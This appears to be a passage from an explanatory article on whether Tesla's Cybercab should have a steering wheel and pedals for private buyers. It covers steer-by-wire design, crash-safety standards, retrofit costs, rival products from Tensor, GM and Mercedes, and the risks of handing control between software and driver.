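By December, neither pressure on Tesla had been strong enough to change the design. The company had avoided the federal limit on exempt vehicles by certifying the car itself. Asked on an earnings call whether the limit applied to Tesla, Moravy answered "No," according to ClubAlfa. The software was also good enough to drive passengers in a few cities. If NHTSA rejects the certification before it drops the brake-pedal rule, Tesla may have to reconsider Denholm's fallback.

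For now, Tesla is moving toward cars without steering wheels. Dow quotes Moravy as saying in October that, as Tesla grew, it would mainly deliver cars designed to be autonomous, starting with the Cybercab. On 18 November, Musk announced a Model Y with no steering wheel or pedals, for groups of six or seven. Stumpf notes in *A Tesla Model Y Without A Steering Wheel Is Coming* that the regular Model Y will stay on sale and that Musk didn't say whether private buyers could buy the new one.

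### What would Tesla have to add?

The steering wheel itself would be easier to add to the Cybercab than to most cars. In a conventional car, a shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. *Tesla Cybercab is the first Tesla with brake-by-wire* (Alvarez, 2026) explains that the Cybercab uses steer-by-wire, in which an electronic system turns the wheels on command. At present, all the commands come from software, and a steering wheel would be a second source.

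Tesla already makes such an electronic steering wheel for the Cybertruck. *Steering Wheel*, in the truck's manual, says that sensors in the steering column detect the driver's steering and transmit it electronically. A consumer version needs backups because, if a sensor fails at 60 mph, the driver has no mechanical shaft to steer with. The engineering firm Munro & Associates found many such backups in the steering when it took a Cybertruck apart, according to The Autopian's *Here’s What Manufacturing Experts Found*.

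Tesla has put a Cybertruck steering wheel in a Cybercab. Lambert (2026), in *First look at Tesla Cybercab’s steering*, describes photos of a test car parked in Berkeley, California. Some of its interior panels were missing, and an exposed steering column ran down to a custom mount with what looked like an adjustable rail. Lambert calls the setup the kind of temporary rig engineers use in a car that wasn't built for a driver.

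A brake pedal would need a sensor, plus a spring or something else to resist the driver's foot. A permanent pedal would also meet the federal requirement for a foot control. Mirrors would be cheap to add.

Crash protection would probably take the most work. In an ordinary car, the driver's frontal airbag is in the middle of the steering wheel. A seat with no wheel in front of it needs that airbag somewhere else, usually in the dashboard, where an added steering column could get in the way. Tesla would have to design a new arrangement and crash-test it. Adding a steering column would also make the car subject to FMVSS 204, a standard that limits the column's movement toward the driver to 5 inches in a 30 mph crash into a barrier.

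Tesla hasn't published what all this would cost. If the parts and assembly came to $1,000 a car, a million cars would cost the company an extra $1 billion. A buyer might pay $31,000 for a car they could drive anywhere, but that price would break Musk's promise to sell one for under $30,000.

### Why Tesla left the controls out

In a taxi that always drives itself, manual controls add cost and are almost never used. Collins describes the Cybercab as using the fewest and lightest parts possible, including body panels of molded plastic. On the day of the Austin launch, Musk wrote on X that Tesla had built the car for "maximally efficient autonomous operation," as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla Cybercab Has No Steering Wheel or Pedals* (2026).

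The controls would also be in the way. Hogan points out that one of the two passengers would sit within reach of a steering wheel that either turned by itself or was disconnected. A passenger who grabbed a connected wheel could cause a crash. With steer-by-wire, Tesla could make the car ignore the wheel while the software was driving, but the passenger would still have less room.

A Cybercab with a steering wheel would also compete with Tesla's own cars, and Teslarati expected it to take sales from the Model 3. Musk had little interest in a cheap conventional car and told investors in October 2024 that a regular $25,000 model would be "pointless."

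Tesla may have another commercial reason, though it hasn't said so. An owner who could drive the car manually could cancel the Autonomy Subscription and keep using the car. At the current fee, each cancellation would lose Tesla almost $3,600 a year.

These are good reasons to leave controls out of a fleet car, but they are much weaker for a private one, because its owner can't send for a different vehicle when a trip goes outside the mapped area.

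### A kit for cars already sold

The car in Berkeley shows that a steering wheel can be physically attached to a Cybercab. Electrek's claim in February that no retrofit could fix a Cybercab if the software failed is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can attach one. But while a trained test driver can use a bare column on a temporary mount, a customer needs one that will protect them in a crash.

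Tesla could design a new variant by choosing the position of the steering column, airbag, pedals and seat before building the first car, and then certify the result. Technicians retrofitting a finished car would have to take apart the front of the interior and fit these parts around what was already there. If they had to remove a dashboard airbag to make room, they would also violate the federal ban on disabling safety equipment, unless the replacement gave the protection the standards require.

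An independent garage couldn't add a working steering wheel without Tesla's help, because the Cybercab's computer would have to accept the wheel's signals and Tesla controls the software. In an older car, a mechanic could connect a wheel to the steering with metal parts.

A new variant would also cost less per car than a retrofit. If the design work and crash tests cost $20 million, that would be $200 per car across 100,000 new cars but $20,000 per car across 1,000 existing ones, which is two-thirds of the Cybercab's price before parts. If Tesla sold only a few private Cybercabs and then had to provide their owners with transportation, it would probably be cheaper to take the cars back and give each owner a Model Y.

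### What other carmakers offer

According to Levin, a private Cybercab would be the first self-driving vehicle sold to the public without a steering wheel or pedals. Other companies working on self-driving for private owners have generally kept the controls. Most of the dates below are targets the companies set in 2025, and such targets often slip.

The Cybercab's closest rival is the Robocar from Tensor, a Californian company that used to develop robotaxis under the name AutoX. Tensor presented it in August 2025 as a Level 4 car for private owners and planned the first deliveries for the second half of 2026. The steering wheel folds away and the pedals retract when the software is driving. Otherwise, the owner brings them back out and drives. The steering wheel contains an airbag, and the dashboard has another for when the wheel is stowed.

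Waymo and Toyota reached a preliminary agreement in April 2025 to explore using Waymo's technology in privately owned cars. They announced no model, price or date at the time, so a buyer can't yet compare such a car with a Cybercab.

General Motors has tried both approaches. It developed the Cruise Origin, a robotaxi without manual controls, and asked NHTSA for an exemption. The Star's article says the agency failed to act for more than two years, and GM scrapped the vehicle in 2024. In October 2025, GM announced an "eyes-off" system for 2028, starting on highways in the Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large electric SUV. The owner will be able to look away from the road while the system drives, but will have to drive the rest of the trip.

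Some private customers have already had Level 3 cars. In 2021, Honda leased 100 sedans in Japan with a system that could drive in traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz later offered Drive Pilot, which in California and Nevada works on certain freeways in daytime traffic at up to 40 mph. When it reaches its limits, it gives the driver about ten seconds to take over. Handelsblatt, a German business newspaper, reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class because of weak demand and high costs.

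| Car or project | Where it drives itself | What the owner does elsewhere | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cybercab | Tesla's service areas | Uses other transport | Orders by invitation since November 2026 |
| Tensor Robocar | Areas and conditions that Tensor supports | Unfolds the wheel and drives | Deliveries planned for late 2026 |
| Waymo and Toyota | Not announced | Not announced | Preliminary agreement, April 2025 |
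| GM eyes-off system | Highways at first | Drives | Planned for 2028 |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Certain freeways, in slow traffic | Drives | Left out of the 2026 S-Class, according to Handelsblatt |

A robotaxi can have a steering wheel and still be inexpensive. The Apollo RT6, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, has a removable steering wheel and costs around $37,000, according to ArenaEV. Building costs in China differ from those in Texas, so that figure is a poor guide to what Tesla would pay.

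Tesla's own nearest equivalent is the Model Y. It has five seats, and its owner can drive it anywhere. If Tesla carries out its plan for the second quarter of 2027, the software will also drive it unsupervised inside the Robotaxi zones. Apart from its lower price, the Cybercab would then have little to justify the missing steering wheel to a private buyer.

### Handing over control

With a steering wheel, the owner in Austin could visit family in San Antonio. The software could drive to the edge of the Austin zone, the owner could drive the highway between the cities, and the software could take over again in San Antonio. If Tesla suspended the service during the day, the owner could drive home from work. An owner who moved to Denver could take the car along.

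But switching control between software and a person can be dangerous. In a 2017 driving simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over after a prompt in non-emergency conditions. At 65 mph, a car travels about 180 feet in 1.9 seconds and nearly half a mile in 25.7 seconds.

This is mainly a problem for Level 3 cars, which depend on a person taking over while the car is moving. A Level 4 car can avoid most of it by parking before the boundary and letting the owner start driving from a standstill. If the owner has fallen asleep, the car stays parked. Tesla would have to choose boundaries near safe places to stop, which are easier to find on suburban streets than on highways.

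Parking first still leaves two problems. An owner who lets the software do nearly all the driving will get out of practice, and may then have to drive in fog or heavy rain because the software won't operate in those conditions. Owners can also lose track of whether the software is driving. For example, an owner might press the brake, not notice that this has switched the software off, and look back at their phone. A clear display and a wheel that moves out of the way should make this mistake less likely.

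### Who would benefit from a wheel?

A licensed driver who often leaves the city would gain the most from manual controls. If they had to rent another car 20 days a year at $60 a day, they would spend $1,200 a year, so controls that added $2,000 to the Cybercab's price would pay for themselves in less than two years.

A blind owner would pay the same $2,000 for a wheel they couldn't use, though it would help if they lived with someone who could drive. It wouldn't get them home alone from outside the zone, and a drunk owner couldn't legally drive home with it either. In Florida, a working wheel within reach could make it legally riskier to ride home after drinking, for the same reason as a working joystick. A wheel that locks away for the whole trip would give the owner a better defense.

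Musk's case for self-driving cars is also a safety argument against manual controls. He told the US transportation secretary in 2025 that autonomous driving would reduce accidents by a factor of ten. If that were true of Tesla's software, an owner who chose to drive by hand would be taking an unnecessary risk. Tesla's record is too short to support the figure. Even if it did, the argument would apply only inside the service area, where the owner can choose to let the car drive. Outside it, an owner who couldn't drive the Cybercab by hand would usually drive another car by hand instead.
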